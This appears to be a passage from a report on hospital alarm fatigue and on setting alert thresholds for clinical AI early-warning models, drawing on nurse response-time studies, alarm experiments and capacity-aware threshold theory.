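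Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms from the monitors of three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The two larger departments averaged an alarm every 30 seconds, or 17 to 18 per nurse per hour, and the rural one had an alarm every two minutes. About 85% were technical alarms, which usually mean that a sensor has slipped or lost its signal. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were false.

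### What cameras recorded in a children's hospital

To study how staff react to alarms, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, 2015). They recorded 210 hours of video, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras in each room covered the monitor, the child, and the doors and windows. The researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in after an alarm, including only alarms that might signal a threat to life and that sounded when no clinician was in the room.

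Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were nonactionable. Inaccurate readings explain only some of this. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms described the child's state correctly, but most of those required no treatment or consultation. Even without any false alarms, only 17% of the remaining alarms in intensive care and under 3% of those on the ward would have been actionable.

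For each alarm, the researchers then counted how many nonactionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Setting | Nonactionable alarms in previous 2 hours | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Slowest quarter took at least | Slowest tenth took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
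| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 44.6 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 63.8 |

In intensive care the median response time became ten times longer. On the ward the median didn't rise steadily, and it was lowest for the children with the most alarms. But the slow responses there did get slower, and after 80 or more nonactionable alarms, a quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer. A hospital that tracks only its median would miss this change, even though slow responses are the most likely to miss a response window.

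The study has several weaknesses. The researchers first approached nurses whose patients were in the top quarter of the unit for alarms, so the alarm counts are probably higher than on a typical shift. They filmed only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The nurses knew they were being filmed, and four of the 36 said this made them respond faster. The busiest intensive care group includes only 27 alarms, and chance could explain its difference from the middle group.

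More seriously, the sample was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or the child's illness, either of which could produce the same pattern without any fatigue. A nurse might respond slowly because they know the child's sensor keeps slipping and setting off alarms, or because they are busy with another sick child, regardless of the alarm history.

### The larger study of 2017

Bonafide's group went back to one of the hospital's medical units and filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. This time they had enough data to adjust for several factors at once. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the children set off 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but it depended heavily on the circumstances:

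| Circumstance | Median response if so (minutes) | Median response otherwise (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| The nurse had only one patient | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| The nurse had less than a year of experience | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| The child was on the complex care service | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| An earlier alarm from the child had needed intervention | 5.5 | 10.7 |
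| No family member was in the room | 6.3 | 11.7 |

Responses also became 15% slower with each hour of the shift, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If that slowdown compounds, responding to an alarm four hours later takes about 75% longer.

The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference. This weakens the 2015 result considerably, because the 2017 study was larger, measured the same exposure and took account of other factors. It doesn't overturn the result entirely, because the steepest slowing in 2015 was in intensive care and the 2017 study covered only a medical unit.

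The average response to the 50 actionable alarms took less than a minute. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* takes this as a sign that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and an average can hide one or two dangerous delays. Fast responses may also have helped make some alarms count as actionable. In the 2015 study, most actionable alarms got that label because someone treated the child or called a colleague. If a nurse came late and the child had already recovered, reviewers could easily class the alarm as nonactionable.

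### Severe alarms in Swedish emergency departments

Johansson and colleagues measured how long staff took to confirm an alarm by pressing a button on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms, such as asystole or very low oxygen, and 132 seconds for less severe ones. When the department had 100 more alarms an hour, the median rose by about 0.8 seconds for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones.

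Staff in these departments therefore kept answering severe alarms quickly even when the monitors were at their noisiest. The times aren't comparable with those from Philadelphia, because pressing a button takes less time than assessing a patient, and staff in an open department are often a few steps from the monitor. The study also counted alarms across the whole department, so it can't show what happened to a nurse who heard far more than the others.

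The researchers also interviewed 20 staff. Some thought the constant noise delayed responses to clinical alarms, while others believed everyone still reacted fast to the severe ones, which fits the measurements better. Several said delays also arose because the whole team shared responsibility for the alarms and nobody was assigned to the central screens, so a person who heard an alarm could assume someone else would deal with it. Such delays could look like alarm fatigue in the data, but quieter monitors would not prevent them.

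### Laboratory experiments on unreliable warnings

Psychologists can vary an alarm's reliability alone in experiments, whereas in a hospital it changes together with workload and illness. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), participants did a tracking task while a detector gave warnings, and they earned bonuses for tracking accurately and answering real warnings quickly. They answered quickly when most warnings were right. At middle to low reliability, their response times split into a fast group and a slow group, and at low reliability most were slow. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) put the change between positive predictive values (the share of alarms that are real) of 39%, where quick responses still dominated, and 25%, where slow ones did.

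Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and counted how often they responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

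Matching sounds reasonable, but it is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true. A person who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). A person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. Neither is acceptable if the alarm might mean a cardiac arrest, because the two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. Answering is worthwhile when:

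harm from ignoring a true alarm ÷ cost of answering a false one > (1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value

At a positive predictive value of 25%, responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if ignoring a true alarm is more than three times as bad as a wasted trip. At 4%, the figure for the deterioration model that Tweedy and colleagues tested, it has to be more than 24 times as bad, and at 1%, more than 99 times. Many hospital alarms would be worth answering even at 1% if a wasted trip meant only a minute of walking. But the nurse may have to leave another sick patient, so a wasted trip is worse when the workload is heavier. Getty and colleagues found that their participants' strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties in the experiment.

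In four experiments by Manzey's group, 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm in about eight seconds. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared, and most people checked nearly every alarm even when 90% were false.

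Making the check take 14 seconds changed little, but adding another task led participants whose alarms were 90% false to go back to ignoring most of them. Checking also reduced how much other work participants completed. Those with unreliable alarms did about a fifth less of it than participants in the first experiment.

The participants were students clicking on a screen. They lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake, and the check always gave the right answer, whereas a nurse who looks at a patient may still be unsure. The experiments are good evidence that reliability alone can change how people respond, but they can't show what the response rate would be on a given ward.

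False alarms may also make a warning less useful to the people who still pay attention to it. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes two driving experiments with warnings that were right about 80% of the time. Early warnings sped up hazard detection by about 0.4 seconds when the errors were only in the timing. When the errors included false alarms, the warnings gave drivers no benefit. The two experiments also differed in how common the hazards were, so false alarms may not fully explain the difference in results.

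### Worn-down attention or sensible judgement

One of the two main explanations for nurses' slow responses is that their attention wears down, which is what "alarm fatigue" usually means. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* describes this in terms of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Each alarm makes the nurse switch tasks and set priorities again, which uses up capacity the nurse will need for the next alarm.

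The other explanation is that nurses sensibly judge which alarms need a quick response. They know that most alarms don't matter, so they use the patient and the type of alarm to estimate whether a given alarm does, and go at once only if it seems likely. Bonafide's group favored this explanation in 2017 and proposed that many of the factors in their results influence these estimates.

The two explanations predict different patterns of delay. If alarms wear down nurses' attention, nurses should respond more slowly to severe alarms as well as trivial ones, and alarms from one patient should delay the response to another. If nurses are judging which alarms to trust, they should still respond quickly to severe alarms and more slowly to the kinds that have proved false before. The 2015 study can't separate the two explanations because it counted earlier alarms from the same child. Eighty useless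 alarms might exhaust a nurse, but the nurse also learns from them that this child's alarms are unreliable.

Most of the other evidence suggests that nurses use judgement when responding to alarms. In a 2017 study, they responded to lethal rhythm alarms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, and they came sooner to children who had needed help before. They came later when a relative was in the room, perhaps because the relative could call for help. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) also concludes that nurses rely on clinical details and context, and reports that they thought intervention was necessary in only 7% of the responses researchers observed.

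In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) saw the same selectiveness in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. They filmed the rooms of ten infants for about 2,400 hours. When the nurse was elsewhere, only 26% of critical alarms brought a nurse to the room within 90 seconds. But half of the low oxygen alarms ended within 10 seconds, before most nurses could have arrived. Nurses were more likely to respond to longer alarms and to alarms for a slow heartbeat. They also came faster to unstable infants than to those with chronic illness.

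Judgement doesn't fully explain the slower responses, because they slowed with each hour of a shift even though an alarm is no less likely to be true in the eighth hour than in the first. Tiredness is one possible reason, but by then nurses also know their patients better and may have more unfinished work. The systematic review describes a study of an adult ward in which nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to those with the fewest. It found no link between response time and the number of false alarms, which is more consistent with a heavy load than with a loss of trust.

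Nurses with at least a year of experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones. HealthDay's headline, *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), attributes this to years of alarms wearing people down. But experienced nurses may also be better at recognizing the alarms that can wait. Telling which explanation is right would require comparing how often each group responded late to actionable alarms, and 50 such alarms are too few to split between the groups.

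Judgement seems to account for most of the measured differences between alarms, and worn-down attention probably adds a smaller delay when staff are busy or late in a shift. The two also interact, since people in the plant simulation judged alarms carefully while they had time to check them but stopped doing so when they had too much else to do.

Sensible judgement can still harm a patient. When a child's sensor is loose, a nurse who expects the next alarm to be false will usually be right, but the child can also deteriorate, and the nurse will then respond late. A nurse who doesn't check an alarm also never learns whether it was true, so a wrong impression of a patient or a system can last a long time.

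### What each explanation means for design

Removing half of a hospital's alarms at random should shorten delays if they are caused by worn-down attention, because nurses would face fewer interruptions. It should do little if nurses respond slowly because they judge the alarms unreliable, since the remaining alarms would be no more reliable. In that case, the hospital would have to remove useless alarms specifically, so that the rest warranted a faster response. Removing false and repeated alarms would help either way, which makes it a safe choice while the causes of the delays remain uncertain.

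The explanations differ more when applied to a new AI system. The model that Tweedy and colleagues tested would have raised 0.21 alerts per patient-day, while the San Francisco monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. Running alongside those monitors, the AI would add about a tenth of one percent to the number of signals, which would hardly tire anyone. But only 4% of its alerts were true, and nurses who judge each source by its record would soon learn to treat them as unimportant. Keeping the number of alerts low therefore solves only part of the problem.

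A hospital can also help staff judge alarms well. In Philadelphia in 2015, most alarms texted the nurse only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to walk to the room or guess. In the survey by Joshi and colleagues, more than half of the nurses wanted to see the heart and breathing traces on their handheld devices. An AI alert could show the readings that raised the score and how they had changed over the past few hours. The plant experiments suggest that letting people check an alarm can prevent most cases of ignoring it, even if the check takes several seconds, as long as they have time.

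Judgement also depends on telling alarms apart. Nurses in the 2017 study could respond quickly to lethal rhythm alarms because they knew which alarms those were. If a hospital's phones use the same tone for cardiac arrests and routine risk scores, nurses can't tell from the sound which alerts need a fast response.

Another approach is to require staff to answer every alarm. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders where people can't check an alarm and a missed event would be disastrous, citing airline pilots, who must follow collision warnings. This isn't practical for bedside alarms. The children in the 2017 study set off about 21 alarms an hour each. A nurse with three such patients would get 64 an hour, so spending one minute on each would take more than the whole shift. A 30-bed ward with Tweedy's model would get about six AI alerts a day, so a rule that someone must see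 the patient every time would be realistic.

How long a nurse takes to answer an alarm depends on how many patients that nurse has. A hospital that uses response times to choose an alert threshold should measure them at its usual staffing, including at night and in the last hours of a shift.

### What fatigue questionnaires measure

Filming nurses is expensive, so most researchers survey them about alarm fatigue instead. Michels and colleagues reviewed 32 publications and found 27 ways of measuring it. Questionnaires were the most common, and nine studies used the Nurses' Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire. Only six studies observed behavior or measured alarms directly. Many publications gave no formal definition of alarm fatigue.

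With so little agreement on what to measure, the results conflict. Some studies found more fatigue in nurses with over ten years of experience, and others found less. The findings also conflict on whether men or women have more fatigue. These differences might reflect real differences between hospitals, or each questionnaire might measure something slightly different.

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review of such surveys, cites one in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This shows that nearly all of those nurses recognized the problem, but not how many alarms they ignored, how late they responded, or whether the alarms mattered. The question also combined silencing alarms with ignoring them, so the result doesn't distinguish neglect from the good practice of silencing a false alarm after looking at the patient.

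The Dutch study allows a rare comparison of self-reports with video, because 56 nurses from the unit also filled in a questionnaire. On video, when the nurse was out of the room, only 26% of critical alarms brought a nurse within 90 seconds. The nurses' reports of their own behavior were fairly accurate, since only 23% said that they went to the room immediately for a critical alarm. But they also said that they didn't receive more alarms than they could handle, so a hospital that asked only about overload would have missed the low response rate.

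Questionnaires can show how alarms affect staff. Stress, frustration and interrupted work matter even if no patient comes to harm, and only the staff can report them. A hospital that wants to know whether someone will come in time should measure response times, including the slowest tenth, and ask staff what caused the delays.

### Deaths and injuries

Researchers study this problem because they fear that a patient will die while an alarm goes unanswered. Drew and colleagues describe a case, widely reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. If the staff really didn't notice the alarms, their failure to respond is hard to explain as a deliberate decision to wait, so the case is some of the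 clearest evidence that repeated alarms wear down attention.

Official bodies see such cases as part of a pattern. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, keeps reports of sentinel events, unexpected events that kill or seriously harm a patient. In 2013 it named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related sentinel events, according to Bonafide and colleagues. The FDA has also warned of deaths after staff silenced monitor alarms.

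These reports establish that patients have died after staff missed or silenced alarms, but not how often this happens or how much of the risk comes from the number of alarms. Hospitals report the cases that end badly, so there is no count of the times when staff were just as overloaded and the patient was fine. Investigators, who already know the outcome, may also attribute a missed alarm to "alarm fatigue" when the alarm was too quiet, the unit was short of staff, or each person thought a colleague was responding.

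*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* concluded that the case for making alarms a national priority rested largely on anecdotes, event databases and small studies. By 2015 only two studies had tested whether staff responded more slowly when there were more alarms. The 2017 and Swedish studies have since added to that evidence, but they also measured response time, so the link from slow responses to patient injury is still an inference. The inference is strong for ventricular fibrillation or stopped breathing, which must be treated within a few minutes, but weak for most other alarms.

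Direct evidence would be hard to collect because actionable alarms are rare. The 2017 study recorded one for every 11 hours of video. If a late response caused serious harm in one out of 100 actionable alarms, researchers would need about 1,100 hours of video to expect a single case, and far more to compare units with many alarms to units with few.

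## Choosing the alert threshold

A hospital has to choose an alert threshold without knowing exactly how much harm its false alerts do. It can still make a reasonable choice by comparing the benefit of a true alert with the harm of a false one.

### The basic rule

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a probability p of deteriorating. If the system raises an alert, there is a probability p that the alert is true, which brings the benefit of acting on it, B. There is a probability 1 − p that the alert is false, which brings its cost, C. On average, the alert is worthwhile when:

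p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the alert threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

If reaching one deteriorating patient is worth 19 wasted visits, the alert threshold is a risk of 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. At the threshold, acting and not acting have the same expected value, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains. A nurse deciding whether to answer an alarm makes a similar comparison but often knows only how reliable such alarms usually are, while the software has a risk estimate for each patient.

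*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a suspected disease. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test in between. Most AI alerts are like ordering a test, because the clinician examines the patient before treating anything. A false alert then leads only to an unnecessary examination, so a fairly low threshold can make sense.

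Most clinicians can't put a number on B or C, but they can say how many patients they would examine to find one who is deteriorating. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors and patients differ in these preferences, so it is worth testing a range of thresholds.

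The rule requires calibrated probabilities, so a score that only ranks patients is not enough, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. A model is calibrated if about 5% of the patients it gives a 5% risk go on to deteriorate. Dividing all of a model's predictions by ten would leave its C-statistic unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same. But a patient with a 40% risk would then be given a 4% risk, which would not trigger an alert at a 5% threshold.

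A threshold can also be badly wrong for a calibrated model. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside alert system whose developers first set an arbitrary threshold of 72%, although deterioration followed within 12 hours in only 4.4% of cases. Just 621 of 160,748 scores crossed it, and the system missed 87% of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated. The developers then changed the threshold to 15.3%, which maximized F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. At that threshold, the model caught 35.2% of the periods before a deterioration, and 27.9% of its alerts were true.

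Researchers often use F1 to pick a threshold, but F1 ignores B and C. The same model could reach 90% sensitivity with about 12 alerts for every true one, and a hospital where visits are quick might prefer that.

### What changes the benefit and the cost

An alert brings its full benefit only if staff respond within the response window. B is therefore the value of treating the patient in time, multiplied by the chance that staff do so. Suppose treating a patient in time is worth 50 wasted visits. If staff reach 90% of patients in time, B is 45 and the threshold is about 2%. If they reach only 30% in time at night, B falls to 15 and the threshold rises to about 6%.

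An alert does less good when nobody is free to answer it, which is a reason to send fewer alerts at night even though patients are already less safe then. A hospital that adds night staff raises B and can then lower the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the available treatment. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk is at least 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

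C rises with the alert burden. The first false alert of a shift may take up a few minutes of a nurse's time, while the tenth may draw the nurse away from another sick patient. *Negative Spillover* (2023) raises this possibility about a trial that randomly assigned intensive care patients to the usual sepsis detection system, alone or with added machine learning alerts. Deaths in hospital were more than 50% lower with the added alerts. However, the alerts may have drawn clinicians away from patients in the comparison group, and part of the difference may have come from those patients doing worse. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a hospital should include this kind of harm to other patients in C.

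C depends on the number of alerts, which depends on the threshold, so a hospital can't settle C before choosing the threshold. It can start with a guess at C, work out how many alerts per shift would result, ask staff what work those alerts would displace, and then revise the guess.

### The cost of finding one more patient

The number of alerts that staff assess for each true case is 1 divided by the positive predictive value, so at a value of 20% they assess five alerts for each true case. Romero-Brufau and colleagues call this the number needed to evaluate. They argue that a positive predictive value below 50%, which would be unacceptable in most diagnostic tests, can be fine for an early warning score because the next step is only a brief assessment.

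This average understates the burden of lowering the threshold, because the additional alerts are less reliable than the existing ones. Moving eCARTv5's threshold from 97 to 93 lowered its positive predictive value from 14.2% to 9.0%. But if sensitivity and predictive value both count individual scores, only about 4% (one in 23) of the additional scores above the threshold were true positives.

*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* reports a similar trade-off on a 24-bed ward for frail older patients. Staff could alert only on a total score of 5 or more, or also whenever a single vital sign was extremely abnormal. The broader rule would find one more true event every ten days but produce about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

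The example ward from the first section has 30 patients and 0.6 deteriorations a day. Its threshold caught 80% of deteriorations, with about 29 false alerts a day. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 50%, with four false alerts a day.

| | Low threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| True alerts per day | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| False alerts per day | 28.8 | 4 |
| Alerts assessed per true case | 61 | 14 |

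The low threshold adds 0.18 true alerts and 24.8 false ones a day, or 138 false alerts for each additional patient found. If staff spend five minutes on each visit, responding to those 138 alerts takes 11.5 hours. A hospital with enough staff might reasonably accept the extra work to prevent a death, but few wards have that much time to spare.

### When staff can assess only six patients a day

Suppose the nurses on this ward have time for six extra assessments a day. With the low threshold, they receive about 29 alerts a day. If they pick six at random, they find about 0.10 deteriorating patients a day (0.48 × 6 ÷ 29.3). The higher threshold is less sensitive, but they receive only 4.3 alerts a day and can usually assess them all, so they find 0.30 deteriorating patients a day, three times as many.

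This result depends on nurses choosing at random which alerts to respond to. If they could see all of the day's alerts at once and assess the six patients with the highest scores, the low threshold would do at least as well as the higher one. In practice, alerts arrive one at a time, and a nurse who gets one at 9 a.m. can't know whether a more serious one will come at noon. Showing the score with each alert would still help nurses choose better than at random.

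The higher threshold also leaves 1.7 assessments unused on an average day. The ward could lower it slightly and find more patients, as long as the total stayed near six.

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, show how to include such limits when judging a model. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus C ÷ B times the number of false positives. Their "realized" net benefit is the net benefit that remains when a hospital's capacity is limited, for example to three free intensive care beds. They found that accounting for the limit changed which strategy was best.

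### When more alerts slow the response

Extra alerts could also do harm by slowing the response to every alert. The share of dangers that staff reach in time equals the sensitivity multiplied by the share of alerts they answer within the window.

In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues found that intensive care nurses answered 75% of alarms within eight minutes when a child had set off few nonactionable alarms, but fewer than half within that time when the child had set off 80 or more.

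Now suppose a danger leaves eight minutes for someone to reach the patient. A system with 80% sensitivity and few false alarms gets a nurse there in time for 60% of dangers (0.80 × 0.75). A system with 95% sensitivity and many false alarms does so for less than 48% (0.95 × 0.50), because nurses answer a smaller share of its alarms in time. The more sensitive system would do better only if nurses answered more than 63% of its alarms in time.

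This example treats an observed association as a cause, which the larger 2017 study reported by Healio did not support. When Bonafide and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their response times, the estimate for the group with the most alarms was 8.5 minutes (margin of error 4.3 to 12.7), compared with an observed median of 16. The calculation also applies better to bedside alarms than to an AI model that raises a few alerts a day. It does show that a hospital can lose all the benefit of higher sensitivity if responses slow down enough.

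### Fitting the threshold to the available staff

In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) mathematically derived the best alert threshold for a service with limited capacity. In their model, an alert raises the chance that a patient joins the queue for a check. Some patients join without an alert, for example because a colleague requests a check. If more patients are waiting than staff can see, the model picks at random who gets checked.

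They illustrate this with 100 people whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each has a 10% chance of entering the queue without an alert and a 60% chance with one. Their numbers imply the following results:

| Who gets an alert | People in the queue | Cases found with 20 places | Cases found with 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 10% | 15 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
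| Top 30% | 25 | 14.2 | 7.1 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 14.0 | 7.0 |

With 20 places, alerting on only the top 10% leaves five empty. Unused capacity is a bigger problem with 40 places. Alerting on the top 40% would then fill only 30 of them and find 21 cases, while alerting on the top 60% would fill all 40 and find 26.

Alerting on too many people causes a different loss, because lower-risk people take places from higher-risk people. The same crowding out happens with too few alerts. If the service has 10 places, people who enter the queue without an alert already fill them. A hospital that only wanted to fill its capacity would therefore send no alerts and find five cases. Alerting on the top 30% overfills the queue but finds 7.1 cases, because most people in the queue are then at high risk.

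Chan and colleagues proved that the best threshold is the smaller of the capacity-matching threshold, which produces just enough alerts to fill all the places, and the score-optimal threshold, which makes the average check as valuable as possible. A smaller threshold produces more alerts, so the hospital should always alert on enough patients to fill its capacity, and sometimes on more. If nobody enters the queue without an alert, as in the example ward, it should alert on just enough patients to fill its capacity.

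The share of patients to alert on under the capacity-matching threshold is:

(places ÷ patients − chance of a check without an alert) ÷ increase in that chance from an alert

Suppose there are 40 places for 200 patients, enough for 20% of them. If each patient has a 10% chance of getting a place without an alert, and an alert raises that chance by 50 percentage points, then the places will be filled on average when (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 0.50, or 20%, of patients receive alerts.

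### The New York sepsis simulation

The researchers tested the theory on records of 85,160 hospital stays at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. They simulated a physician assistant who covers 200 patients per shift and can check 10 to 100 of them. A check counted as a success if the patient developed sepsis within eight hours. They used the 10% and 50-point figures from the formula above, and compared the Epic sepsis model with one they trained themselves.

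For the Epic model, the score-optimal threshold alerts on the top 8% of patients, or 16 out of 200. This is the best choice if the assistant has time for at most 28 checks per shift. If there is time for more, the hospital should lower the threshold to use the extra time.

In the same study, two fixed thresholds that a hospital might choose for accuracy alone, alerting on the top 20% or the top 40% of patients, lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold. Making up a 40% loss would take about 67% more staff time. Among 200 patients, however, that loss would be at most about half a sepsis case per shift. Only about 0.7% of the observations in the data came within eight hours before sepsis, so 200 patients would include one or two cases per shift.

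The Epic model had a higher AUC (another name for the C-statistic) than the researchers' model, 0.826 compared with 0.806. But when the assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks, the researchers' model found 13% more cases on average and up to 23% more. It was better at picking out cases among the patients with the highest scores, who are the only ones the assistant can check when time is short. Above 40 checks, the two models were nearly equal. A third model, with an AUC of 0.854, did no better than the researchers' model.

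Chan and colleagues therefore propose an "operational AUC", which averages a model's performance over only the thresholds a hospital would use given its capacity. For a capacity of 10 to 30 checks, it was 0.39 for their model and 0.34 for Epic's, so it correctly ranked their model higher. To calculate it, a hospital has to know how its capacity varies and how often alerts lead to checks.

The results depend on several assumptions. The most obvious is random allocation, since a physician assistant might well see the patients with the highest scores first. When the researchers simulated that order, their threshold stayed close to the best one except at very low capacity, while the fixed thresholds lost up to 50%. The 10% and 50-point figures came from a clinician at the hospital, not from measurements. The simulation also assumes that every patient who needs treatment and gets a check is treated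 in time.

Another assumption in the model is that an alert has the same effect on staff however many others they receive. The evidence on false alarms makes this more doubtful. If staff trust alerts less as the number of false ones grows, the best threshold is probably higher than the theory suggests. The advice to send more alerts than staff can answer is the part of the theory most likely to fail on a real ward.

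### A procedure for choosing

A hospital should first estimate how many extra assessments its staff can do on each shift. The example ward's six a day might be three during the day, two in the evening and one at night. The higher threshold produces 4.3 alerts a day, or about 1.4 per shift if they arrive evenly. Staff could handle that comfortably during the day but not at night, so the night shift needs either a higher threshold or help from elsewhere. The hospital also needs to know how often staff check patients with and without an alert. Rough figures are enough, because in a simulation by Chan and colleagues, estimates from only 100 past records gave results within about 1% of the best possible.

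Next, the hospital should run the model on its own past records and plot sensitivity against alerts per day for every threshold. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* has a good example, based on 60,251 patient-days in children's intensive care. The plot has separate curves for models that update every 1, 2 or 12 hours and for different snooze settings, because both change the number of alerts. Sensitivity should count only alerts that come early enough for someone to act.

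A threshold chosen elsewhere can work poorly in a new setting, and some sepsis models have performed much worse in hospitals than their developers reported. Even a familiar score may need a new threshold when measurements become more frequent. Earlier studies of ward patients recommended thresholds of 3 or 4 for a common early warning score. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* found that those two thresholds gave the most false alarms when the score was calculated from wireless sensor data on surgical wards, and it suggests using 5 instead.

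The hospital can then choose the threshold with the highest sensitivity that its staff can handle, and check that the last alerts it adds are worth the extra work. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" between too many alerts and too few, because staff who rarely get an alert may not remember what to do. If the sensitivity at the chosen threshold is too low to be safe, lowering the threshold won't help, and the hospital needs more staff or a better model.

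Some hospitals choose a threshold that gives the positive predictive value they want. In *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023), a hospital network predicted which patients would go home within 48 hours and wanted about 70% of those predictions to be right. A threshold of 50% achieved this but found only 60% of the discharges. With lower thresholds, the model found 75% of the discharges, and 62% of its predictions were right. This was probably a good tradeoff, since a wrong discharge prediction does little harm.

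Finally, the hospital should repeat the calculation for each unit and for different groups of patients. If another ward of the same size had half as many deteriorations, staff would make about 28 assessments per true case at the higher threshold, instead of 14. Sensitivity could also average 50% overall but be 60% in one group and 30% in another. If the model underestimates the risk for older patients, for example, a single threshold will produce too few alerts for them.

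These checks need a lot of data. The example ward has about 18 deteriorations a month. If the model catches nine of them, its true sensitivity on that ward could be anywhere from 26% to 74%. A year of records would narrow the range to about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate.

### Several thresholds with different responses

A hospital doesn't have to give every alert the same response. Each response has its own cost and benefit, and therefore its own threshold. For illustration:

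| Response | Wasted responses that one true case is worth | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the patient on a dashboard | 99 | 1% |
| Send a nurse within the hour | 19 | 5% |
| Call the rapid response team | 4 | 20% |

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) suggests showing staff its model's score at all times and sending alerts only for the patients at highest risk. At the threshold that maximized F1, the model raised about three false alerts for each true one and caught only 26.6% of deteriorations.

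Alerts in higher tiers can be much more reliable. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, the share of true alerts rose from 25% for the weakest to 66% for the strongest. The researchers used past records, so they couldn't measure whether staff would respond to the tiers differently.

A threshold can also apply to a change in risk. The hospital network raises a red alert when a patient's predicted risk of death is high, or when it has changed by more than a set amount since the previous day. The second condition can draw attention to a patient who is getting worse but whose risk is still moderate.

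Even weak alerts use up staff time. Chan and colleagues simulated a flag on the electronic chart, which raised the chance that staff would check a patient by 10 percentage points, and a direct page to the nurse, which raised it by 50. When the hospital could send only 20 pages per shift, a policy that flagged every patient and ignored capacity when setting the threshold for pages lost up to about 60% of the benefit. The flags led staff to check low-risk patients, which left less time for higher-risk patients. When pages were unlimited, the best policy needed only one threshold.

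### Fixed quotas and busy days

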